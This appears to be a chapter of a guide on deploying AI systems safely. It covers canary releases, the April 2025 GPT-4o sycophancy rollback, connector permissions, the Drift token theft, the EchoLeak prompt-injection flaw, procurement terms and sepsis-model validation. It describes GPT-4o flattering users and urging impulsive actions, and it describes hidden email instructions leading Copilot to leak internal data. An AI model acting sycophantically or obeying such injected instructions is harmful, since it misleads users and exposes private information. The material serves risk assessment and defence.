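Under the *rule of three*, after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. IMDA's guide suggests 100 to 200 prompts for a wide topic. If a product passes all 200, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would mean 15,000 failures a day at a million conversations a day. The guide also underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. It says that about 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence, but they would do so only about 63% of the time. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

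Few integrators can prepare and mark that many test cases. A canary release gets the numbers from real use. Suppose a harm occurs once in 20,000 conversations, the product has a million conversations a day, and 1% of them go to the new version. That is 10,000 conversations, so the chance of at least one case in a day is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ 39%.

By the rule of three, a 95% chance of at least one case takes 60,000 conversations, or six days. But a case helps only if somebody notices it. If people notice one case in ten, a 95% chance of noticing at least one takes 60 days.

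| Share on the new version | Cases a day | Time to a 95% chance of noticing one, if every case comes to light | The same, if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 6 days | 60 days |
| 10% | 5 | 14 hours | 6 days |
| 100% | 50 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours |

Releasing to a larger share reveals the fault sooner, but the number of people harmed by then is the same in every row, about three if every case is noticed and about 30 if one in ten is. A canary release mainly reduces the harm done after the first report. If the integrator needs two days to understand the report and switch back, one more person is harmed at 1%, compared with a hundred at full release. Better reporting helps at every stage. Raising the share of cases noticed from one in ten to one in two would cut the 60 days to 12 without exposing anyone else.

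These calculations assume that the old version never causes this harm. Suppose it does so once in 40,000 conversations. In six days the canary group would produce 1.5 cases on average if the new version were no worse, and three if it caused the harm twice as often. A version that was no worse would still produce three or more cases about 19% of the time, so the integrator would have to wait much longer to tell the two possibilities apart.

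They also assume that the harm affects users at random. The 50 daily cases at full release might instead always involve the same 50 people, perhaps because they are in a crisis that the product handles badly. If the canary group is a fixed 1% of users, the chance that it includes at least one of them is again about 39%, but running the test for two months does not raise that chance because nobody new joins the group. An integrator that suspects such a pattern should change the members of the group, or recruit people in that situation for supervised tests.

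### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. More users would not have prevented the failure, because the company was measuring the wrong thing. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of OpenAI's two accounts of the failure, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

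OpenAI had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new *reward signal*, a score the model is trained to raise. The new signal drew on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Outsiders cannot test this explanation.

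Before release, OpenAI ran offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests, which could block a release, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. In an *A/B test*, which compares two versions by giving them to different groups of users, the company tracked ratings, stated preferences and patterns of use. The offline results generally looked good, and the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and company researchers were studying related problems.

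OpenAI has experts talk to each new model before launch. Some of them reported that this update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy and some worried more about tone and style. The company weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call".

The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because users' ratings had helped both to train the new version and to judge it. If people tend to reward agreement, a model trained on their ratings will become more agreeable and then score well on a test that uses the same ratings. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely but still missed this fault. The experts' impressions were vague, but they were independent of the ratings, so they deserved more weight than so few opinions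 would usually get.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. An integrator can follow the same two steps if the old version still exists. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the update had gone to everyone within about a day, so most of what OpenAI learned in those days came after the full release.

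Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected that users would hardly notice it. The promise about blocking launches matters most, since the company already had a warning when it decided to go ahead. It is also the hardest to keep, because no one can define "felt off" as a condition in advance. One workable rule would be to hold a release for a few days whenever an expert objects, and to use the time to turn the objection into a test.

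### Harms that build up slowly

Some harms take longer to appear than an ordinary trial lasts. A caseworker who checks every summary in the first week may have stopped checking by the tenth. Someone who asks a chatbot for marriage advice may like each answer and still be worse off after a few months. If a harm takes eight weeks to develop, a six-day trial will miss it even with ten million users, because none of them will have used the product long enough to be harmed.

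In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the reversal, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Its two accounts support the view that immediate approval can be a poor guide to what is good for people, though neither measured a harm that built up over weeks. Many integrators rely on immediate approval because the data arrive overnight.

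One remedy is to keep a small, randomly chosen group on the old version for months after everyone else has moved, and to compare the two groups on a later outcome that matters, such as how many decisions a tribunal overturns on appeal. Each person has to stay on one version. If the software picks a version separately for each conversation and sends 1% to the new one, a person who has ten conversations a day will use the new version about once every ten days, too rarely for any slow effect to develop. Keeping people on one version conflicts with the advice to change the members of a canary group, so a product that faces both kinds of risk needs two groups.

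Keeping some users on the old version puts them at a disadvantage if the new one is better, and customers may object to colleagues having different tools. The integrator can instead interview early users again after three months, or include a few summaries with a known omission in a training exercise and see whether experienced users still notice what is missing. These checks are weaker than a comparison between random groups, but they take little effort and would at least reveal a sharp drop in attention.

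### Features that are on by default

ChatGPT's users received the April update without choosing it, as happens with most changes to online software. When an integrator adds an AI feature to a product people already have and turns it on by default, they get the feature without first deciding whether to adopt it. That decision is an informal check, because someone deciding whether to install a tool has some reason to ask what it is for and what it costs.

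On 31 October 2024, Microsoft built its assistant Copilot into its Microsoft 365 Personal and Family plans in Australia, which include Word, Excel and Outlook. The yearly price of a Personal plan rose from A$109 to A$159 and that of a Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Australia's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, announced a lawsuit in October 2025 in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft led about 2.7 million customers with automatic renewal to believe that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but customers saw it only after they had begun to cancel. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid this plan deliberately to keep more people on the higher-priced ones.

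Microsoft (2025) apologised ten days after the court filing, conceding that it "could have been clearer". It offered to refund the difference to Australian subscribers who received its email and moved to the Classic plan by the end of the year, but it is contesting the case. According to *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), a summary of the defence by the Australian law firm Maddocks, Microsoft does not dispute that its two emails and a blog post left out the Classic plan. The company argues that software subscribers expect the product to keep changing, and that the Classic plan was a temporary offer to keep customers who were about to leave. Maddocks thinks the first argument explains why Microsoft added Copilot but does not excuse its failure to mention the Classic plan. The court had not ruled when the firm wrote in July 2026.

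Authorities elsewhere have responded differently to much the same conduct. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation in June, saying that Microsoft appeared to have moved customers to the more expensive plan unless they withdrew. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation in July, and the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026) says the authority has made no finding. New Zealand's Commerce Commission declined to investigate a complaint from the consumer group Consumer NZ.

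All these cases are about price and the information given to customers. They don't address whether Copilot was safe for the households that received it, and consumer law of this kind may not settle that question even if Microsoft loses. The cases also concern home users, but businesses can find AI features added to their existing contracts too.

Microsoft's argument about subscriptions is partly right. Few people want to approve every improvement to a word processor, and security fixes should reach everyone without needing their approval. An AI feature is different when it can mislead its user or costs extra. If it is turned on for everyone, the number of people who have it is a poor measure of how many want it, and the number who use it includes some who clicked a new button by accident. The integrator also has less time to find faults before many people are using the feature. It can keep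 some of that time by leaving the feature off at first and inviting a random selection of customers to turn it on, which would also show how many decline.

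## Connecting the system to data and other software

A feature that only writes text can mislead readers. Once somebody connects it to a mailbox or case files, it can also reveal other people's information. If the connection allows changes, the feature can alter records or spend money before anyone has read its output. Connecting it often takes a few clicks, so the connection may get less attention than the purchase did.

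### How a text-producing model comes to act

A language model produces only text. To let it act, the integrator adds software that runs a loop. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of *tools*, each with a name and a description. One tool might search a case file and another might send an email. If the model's reply names a tool and gives the details it needs in an agreed format, the software carries out the action, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with an ordinary answer.

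A *connector* is software that links the product to one outside system. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent gives Google Drive as an example. The connector needs proof that it is allowed to open the account, usually an *access token*, a string of characters that works like a key. In many systems, anyone who copies the token can use it.

Many connectors get access through *OAuth*, a standard that lets a user give one program access to an account in another without handing over the password. The user sees a list of permissions, or *scopes*, and clicks "Allow". The program then receives an access token, which often expires within hours. In many cases it also receives a *refresh token*, which it can exchange for new access tokens for months without further approval. Other connectors use an *API key*, which typically works until someone cancels it.

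The permissions therefore come from the token, and the model cannot extend them. If the summariser's token allows only reading, the summariser cannot delete a file, even if the model makes a mistake or a tenant's letter contains an instruction to delete it. Telling the model never to delete anything protects the office much less, because this works only if the model follows the instruction.

### The Model Context Protocol

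Connecting AI products to data used to be laborious because every new data source needed its own connector. Linking 10 AI products to 50 business systems could require 500 connectors (10 × 50). If all of them follow one standard, 60 pieces of software are enough (10 + 50). Anthropic published such a standard, the Model Context Protocol, on 25 November 2024 and made it free for anyone to use (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024).

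Under the protocol, the owner of a data source runs a *server*, and the AI product connects to it as a *client*. Each server lists tools, documents and ready-made prompts, which the model can use by sending requests (Willison, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). At launch, Anthropic supplied servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other common systems. Block and Apollo had already built the protocol into their systems, and four makers of programming tools were working with it. Connected models could both read and change data in other applications (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic open-sources protocol for connecting AI models to datasets and tools*, 2024).

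OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, adopted the standard within a year. In October 2025 it released a kit for building apps inside ChatGPT that uses the protocol, according to the blog techntrek (2025). This is good evidence that the standard spread quickly among companies that build AI products, but not of how many offices had switched on a connector.

The first adopters began using the protocol before it had rules on authorisation. The earliest servers ran on the user's own computer, where they could mostly rely on access the user already had. A revision in March 2025 added OAuth-based rules for servers that products reach over the internet. Another in June was intended to stop a token meant for one server from working at another. The rules are optional, and they cover only how a program proves that it has permission. Someone in the organisation still has to decide whether that permission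 is wider than the job requires.

Attackers also target the software that handles connections, since it holds access keys to many systems. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in early 2026 attackers published an altered release of LiteLLM, a program for sending requests to different models. The release stole users' cloud credentials. A fault in such software can reach many products, as can a fault in a shared model. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) found that 42.8% of the models it studied relied on other models.

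### Why access outlives its purpose

A missing permission produces an error message on the first day and somebody fixes it, but nobody has a reason to look for an unnecessary one because it produces no error. Integrators can avoid complaints by requesting broad permissions at the start, and an administrator who wants the tool to work is likely to accept them.

Suppose the housing office connects its summariser to the appeals mailbox for a six-week trial. The trial ends and the administrator who set it up changes jobs, but the refresh token keeps working. A year later her successor finds the connection in a list of thirty. He doesn't know what it is for and leaves it alone because removing it might stop somebody's work. Meanwhile the integrator has added a feature that drafts replies, and it uses the permission from the trial, so nobody at the office has had to grant a new one.

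### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used connections of this kind to steal data from hundreds of companies. Many companies that used Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for websites, had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. The attackers broke into Salesloft's systems and took the tokens for these connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attackers exported large volumes of data between 8 and 18 August and then searched it for passwords and keys. Even a thorough test of the chatbot's answers would have missed the danger, because the attackers did not need to trick the chatbot.

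Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By the following month, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach had affected them, according to a later report in The Hacker News (2025). Some of the 700 may have lost nothing, and the count of 22 excludes any affected companies that stayed silent.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, reported that the attackers stole the text of its customer support cases, including contact details and anything customers had pasted into a message. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in that text and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious activity involving those tokens, and the attackers did not get into its services, but it expected them to use the stolen information in later attacks.

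Cloudflare used Drift so that visitors to its website could contact the company. A contact tool may have to create a support case, but it has no obvious need to read all the old ones. The attackers also took tokens for Drift's email connection, but narrower access limited the damage there. Larsen and colleagues found that the attackers could open only the Google accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, not others at the same company. Elastic, a software company, found one exposed email account and no intrusion into its Salesforce data.

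Customers had little chance of seeing the problem in advance. The intrusion at Salesloft had begun in March, according to its *Trust Center*. The company at first said, incorrectly, that only connections to Salesforce were affected. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reported in September that Salesloft had still not explained why it kept the tokens in the cloud environment from which the attackers took them. Customers could not have fixed these problems, but they could have limited what a stolen token gave access to.

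### The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Attackers can also misuse a connection without stealing a token. In January 2025 the security company Aim found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to disclose internal information, without the employee clicking on anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public register of security flaws, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

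*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft said it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. The article does not say how many organisations were exposed. EchoLeak is therefore evidence of a serious weakness, but not of actual harm. The repair took about five months, partly because Microsoft found in May that its first attempt, in April, had left related problems. During that time, customers used the product without knowing about the flaw.

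Adir Gruss, one of Aim's founders, blames a basic feature of AI agents, which process trusted instructions and untrusted material together. Authorisation rules do not help, because Copilot had permission to read the files. Gruss feared that other agents could have the same weakness, including those connected through the Model Context Protocol. Aim has an interest in alarming people because it sells protection against such attacks, but later evidence supports the concern. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-42824* record two more flaws in 2026 that could make Copilot disclose information. Microsoft had fully dealt with both and told customers they did not need to act. This saves customers work, but they may learn of a flaw only after their exposure to it has ended.

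### Reviewing what the system may do

A deployer can't find or repair most of these flaws, so its best protection is to limit what the system can reach. The review should come before anyone connects live data, and it begins with a list of everything the system can read, change and send out. The housing office's list might look like this.

| Connection | Can read | Can change | Can send out | Narrower version |
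|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case files | Every tenant's file, with medical letters | Nothing | Nothing | Only the file open on the screen |
| Appeals mailbox | Mail from anyone | Folders and labels | Nothing | Only messages a caseworker selects |
| Outgoing mail | Nothing | The "Sent" folder | Mail to any address | Drafts that a caseworker sends |

The office should compile the list from its own systems' settings, which often include connections the AI supplier doesn't know about. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* recommends asking what data an agent processes beyond what the task needs. A caseworker's calendar, for example, may contain her children's medical appointments. The list should also include the supplier's own suppliers. Between February and May 2026, Salesloft announced three new companies that would process data for Drift and its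 other services.

The reviewer then looks for connections that are dangerous together. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. Each row of the table supplies one of these. A reviewer who considered the rows separately might approve all three, so the office has to review the whole set whenever somebody adds a connection.

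Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. For the housing office, the easiest option is probably to let the tool write drafts and have caseworkers send them, although links and web requests can also carry data out. Damage to records requires only outside content and permission to make changes. An email falsely stating that the rent has been paid could lead an agent to clear a tenant's arrears, so a person should approve changes based on outside messages.

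Once the dangerous combinations are gone, the office grants the least access that works. It can start with almost none and add a permission when a real task fails without it. OpenAI describes this approach for Presence, its service for deploying agents in companies, where an agent gets only the knowledge and access its job requires and the customer decides when a person must approve or take over. The tool should also have its own account. If it works through a caseworker's account, it can usually open everything she can, including folders that somebody forgot to lock. With narrow access, staff will run into refusals, and unless they can get a justified permission quickly, some will paste the files into a private chatbot instead.

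Every permission also needs an expiry date. For a trial, this should be the last day of the trial, so that the connection ends unless someone decides to keep it. Replacing keys regularly is a separate precaution that limits how long a stolen key works. Cloudflare began replacing the keys for its connected services every week after the theft. The attackers had first entered its Salesforce account about four and a half days before they took the data, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had roughly a 65% chance (4.5/7) of falling within that period. Even then, the attackers might have stolen the new key from Salesloft, as they had the old one.

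Logs should record what the tool read, what it did and whose request it was carrying out. The office should store them where the tool's account cannot delete them, because the people who attacked Cloudflare tried to erase the evidence, and the company had to reconstruct events from other records. A cap on how many records a connection can read in an hour would do more to prevent such a theft than the alerts Cloudflare recommends for large exports and for logins from unfamiliar places. The attackers' final export took just over three minutes, too little time for most offices to react to an alert.

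Finally, the office should practise cutting the tool off. It should withdraw the tool's permission at a quiet time, check that the tool's next request fails, look for a second way in, such as an API key, and note what else stops working. Salesloft cancelled its customers' OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to cancel those keys themselves in each of the other applications.

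The office must also be able to do this without waiting for its supplier. Salesloft cut Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, and Cloudflare heard about the breach three days later. Elastic received no notice that it was affected and found its exposed account itself. A contract can require faster notice, but a supplier can't report a breach it hasn't discovered.

### OpenClaw and Dots

An organisation can't carry out such a review if it doesn't know it has the tool. OpenClaw spread this way in early 2026. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger began this open-source agent as a hobby project and first released it, under another name, in November 2025. It runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through chat apps, and can read files, run commands and use the accounts its user connects. It was free to download, so no purchasing officer had to approve it. An employee who installed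 it on a work laptop could give it much of her own access to her employer's systems.

OpenClaw had some safeguards at launch, but users largely had to set them up. A careful user could run it on a separate machine or in an isolated environment with few permissions. That was reasonable for a project shared among programmers who understood the risk, but much less suitable for the wider public, which OpenClaw reached within weeks.

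OpenAI's Dots do similar work but came with more protection. They are agents that keep working between conversations, for instance by watching for a rise in the user's internet bill and looking for a better deal. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), published at the launch on 29 September, lists a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins, rules that users can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. Each dot has its own computer and works only in the apps its user connects. By December, US subscribers could also let dots make purchases, which they approve through a feature called Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

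A separate computer protects the files on the user's laptop, which OpenClaw could often read, but not a mailbox the user has connected. The separate check is less useful the more often it misses harmful actions, so a buyer should ask OpenAI how often that happens.

OpenAI also widened access in steps. Dots were first available to subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which costs at least $100 a month, and some users of the cheaper Plus plan tried them in November. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited start would help OpenAI and its users learn how people use them. When OpenAI opened dots to all Plus subscribers on 2 December, it said better efficiency had made this possible. It may also have reviewed their safety, but the condition it named publicly was efficiency.

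On the same day, dots became "enabled by default" on ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Employees may therefore have an agent before anyone has reviewed what it should have access to. An administrator who wants that review to come first has to switch dots off until the review is done.

Keverenge reports that OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses. Strangers could then write to an agent, and it could write back. A dot with access to private files would have all three parts of Willison's combination, even at an office that had chosen not to connect a mailbox.

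## Buying an AI system and testing it where it will be used

Before signing a contract, a deployer can ask for evidence, try the product on its own cases and easily turn it down. The supplier also has the strongest reason to cooperate then. But many AI systems come into use without anyone making a full purchasing decision.

### Free trials, introductory prices and features in existing software

A free trial often begins when a supplier approaches one team. Because the team pays nothing, it may not have to involve the purchasing office, and the trial can continue long after people have forgotten what they wanted to learn from it. NHS staff in England took up AI note-taking tools partly in this way. BusinessCloud reported that several unapproved tools were in use, "often on free trials or without formal commissioning". A trial is one of the best ways to learn about a product, as long as it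 has an end date, a question to answer and a named person who will decide what happens next.

The US government accepted introductory offers on a much larger scale. In August 2025 OpenAI offered each federal agency a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 (OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025)). The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged the deal through its OneGov programme. GSA later announced that xAI was offering its Grok models for $0.42 per agency. Google and Anthropic also had OneGov deals.

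The $1 offer ended on 30 September 2026. Under the new agreement, which runs to the end of 2028, agencies pay half the normal price for what they use, with no minimum. OpenAI also waived a $15 monthly fee per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. By then more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT. The Google and Anthropic offers were due to end on the same day, and GSA had not announced a renewal of either when FedScoop reported the new deal.

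GSA says that agencies had wanted to try the technology before a lengthy purchase, and that paying by use is the next step as they build AI into their regular operations. This is a fair case for a cheap first year, and the new terms are mild, since an agency can stop without a penalty. But agencies start paying the normal price only after their staff have got used to the tool. Suppose an agency has 5,000 regular users whose requests would cost $30 each a month at full price. It paid $1 for the first year and will now pay $900,000 a year. It could have estimated that bill in the first month, when dropping the tool would still have been easy. GSA puts the savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, but a discount doesn't show that an agency needed the tool or that the tool works well.

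Buyers also get AI through software they already have under contract. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) reports that suppliers regularly activate AI in existing products, sometimes without the buyer's knowledge and often without any contract term to govern it. The paper summarises a half-day workshop that the British technology trade body held in March with suppliers, buyers, lawyers and risk managers. The workshop cannot measure how common this is, though suppliers as well as buyers took part.

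Some AI reaches buyers through their existing suppliers. In a survey of US hospitals, 31.5% were using generative AI built into their patient-record system in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, though many of them may have chosen it deliberately. A simple rule for other buyers is to keep a new AI feature off until the person who would have approved its purchase has looked at it.

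### Terms to settle before signing

The US government's rules for its own agencies are a useful starting point for any buyer. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22), issued in 2025 by the White House budget office (OMB), covers contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025 and older contracts extended after that date. The table compares its terms with what a buyer should try to secure.

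| Term | What the buyer needs | What M-25-22 asks of agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Test evidence | Results for the product and version on offer, including its failures | Must test proposed systems as far as practicable; contracts must describe the supplier's testing |
| Notice of changes | Warning of a new model or feature, with time to test again | "Should consider" requiring notice of new AI features |
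| Audit rights | Access to test the running system, and records after an incident | Contracts must allow regular monitoring and evaluation |
| Data return | An export in a common format, then deletion | Contracts must address portability, and must bar training of public or commercial AI on non-public data without consent |
| Exit help | Continued service during a move, and help at an agreed price | Contracts must protect against lock-in, for example by transfer of knowledge |
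| Liability | A statement of who pays for which harm, and up to what amount | No requirement |

M-25-22 is strongest on testing. When an agency evaluates a system independently, it must use test data it has defined itself, as similar as possible to the data in real use. The supplier should not have access to the test data, because it could then adjust the product to pass. If the supplier runs the tests, the agency must ask for enough detail to verify or reproduce the results where feasible.

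The rules on changes are much weaker. OMB does encourage agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before it goes live, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one fails. A buyer should also ask for notice of changes to the product's standing instructions and to the data it can access. The notice a developer gives before retiring a model is a separate contract term.

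Liability may be the hardest term to obtain. techUK describes it as "almost entirely unresolved", with organisations falling back on general contract and negligence law. If the housing office's contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, the supplier would owe at most $40,000, however many tenants lost an appeal because of a missing medical letter. The tenants would probably claim against the office, since it made the decisions. Even if the supplier won't raise the limit, the office should know about it before deciding how to use the summaries.

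M-25-22 also exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them. Agencies consider whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that corrects grammar is probably exempt, but probably not if staff use it mainly for its AI functions. Case-management software made for housing offices would fall under the rules because the public cannot readily buy it. The exception avoids a great deal of paperwork for features such as spelling checkers, but it also covers some products in which a supplier can switch on AI after the purchase.

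### Buyers with little leverage

A small buyer must often accept the supplier's standard contract or go without the system. According to techUK, buyers lack either the leverage or the technical knowledge to demand better disclosures. Few ask for a *model card*, a developer's summary of a model's tests and limits, largely because purchasing staff can't yet interpret one.

The housing office can still put its questions in writing. A supplier with test results for the current version loses little by sending them, and a refusal is a reason to rely more on the office's own test. Without negotiating, the office can also sign for one year instead of three, use summaries only to prepare for phone calls, keep the original files in its own system, and set aside money for leaving the supplier. If the contract doesn't require the supplier to give notice of changes, the office can run the same twenty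 files through the product every month and compare the results.

Buyers can also negotiate together. *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026) reports that NHS England's Midlands region chose Heidi as its sole supplier of AI note-taking in July 2026. A region has far more bargaining power than one doctor's practice, and it can pay for a better test. But a fault in the shared product then affects every organisation that uses it.

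### Why a supplier's results may not hold locally

A supplier can report its tests honestly and still mislead a buyer, because the results depend on which cases were tested and what the testers counted as success. The summariser may have done well on typed files from one city but do badly on handwritten files from another. Its makers may have counted a summary as complete if it mentioned an illness, even though an appeal depends on the date of the diagnosis.

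The best-documented example is a model that Epic Systems released in 2018 to warn hospital staff which patients were likely to develop sepsis. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's patient-record software. The model was a statistical formula, not a language model, and it turned a patient's data into a risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before outsiders had adequately evaluated it.

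Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared its scores with a definition of sepsis based on official criteria. The results below are for an alert at a score of 6 or higher. The study's abstract gives the totals, the alerts and the missed cases, and the other figures follow by subtraction.

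| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (843 of 2,552), a share known as its *sensitivity*. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors already knew about many of those cases. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, or about one useful warning for every 38 patients flagged.

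Epic reported a much better *area under the curve* (AUC) than the Michigan team found, 0.76 to 0.83 compared with 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the difference. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. A high score could therefore count as a correct prediction even if it was useless as a warning because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but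 used a definition that means little to hospitals or patients.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The study covered only one health system, so it could not show how the model performed elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* later reported AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, as the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports. A hospital therefore could not have relied on either Epic's figure or Michigan's.

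The share of correct alerts would change even if the model worked equally well everywhere. Let *s* be the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert, *f* the share of other stays that trigger one, and *p* the share of all stays with sepsis. The share of alerts that are correct is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

At Michigan, *s* was 33%, *f* 17% and *p* 6.6%, so 12% of alerts were correct. In a hospital where only 2.2% of stays involve sepsis, the same *s* and *f* would make 4% of alerts correct, or one in 24. Staff there would have more reason to ignore them. Because *s* and *f* also vary between hospitals, a buyer can use the formula to spot a possible problem but still needs to test the system.

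### The revised sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it with its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems, starting as soon as each had switched to it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

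The new version is clearly better, but it still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the system flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss many more cases than it expected.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet. The study excluded the 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan that had already met the criteria by then. If these cases are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

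Results also depend on what is counted. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when the researchers judged each stay as a whole, but 0.75 when they judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. The second figure is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert appears, so a buyer should ask which kind of figure a supplier is quoting.

All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients before using it, so the study cannot show how well it works without that step. The researchers also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions by running them in parallel, but they write that this was not feasible because the hospitals depended on the models for care. By then, even a model with poor results was hard to switch off for a test. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals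 were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### How many hospitals check

Hospitals that buy a predictive model don't always test it on their own patients. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) describes an analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues of 2,425 US hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

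Hospitals reported these figures themselves and could count anything from a full study to a quick look at a spreadsheet. The shares had also risen by the next year's survey, but the differences between hospitals are probably more lasting. Local checks were more common at hospitals that had built their own models, made a healthy profit or belonged to a larger group, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Nong points out that small and rural hospitals tend to buy models off the shelf, which the makers may have designed for quite different patients. The hospitals that most need to test their models are therefore often the least able to do so.

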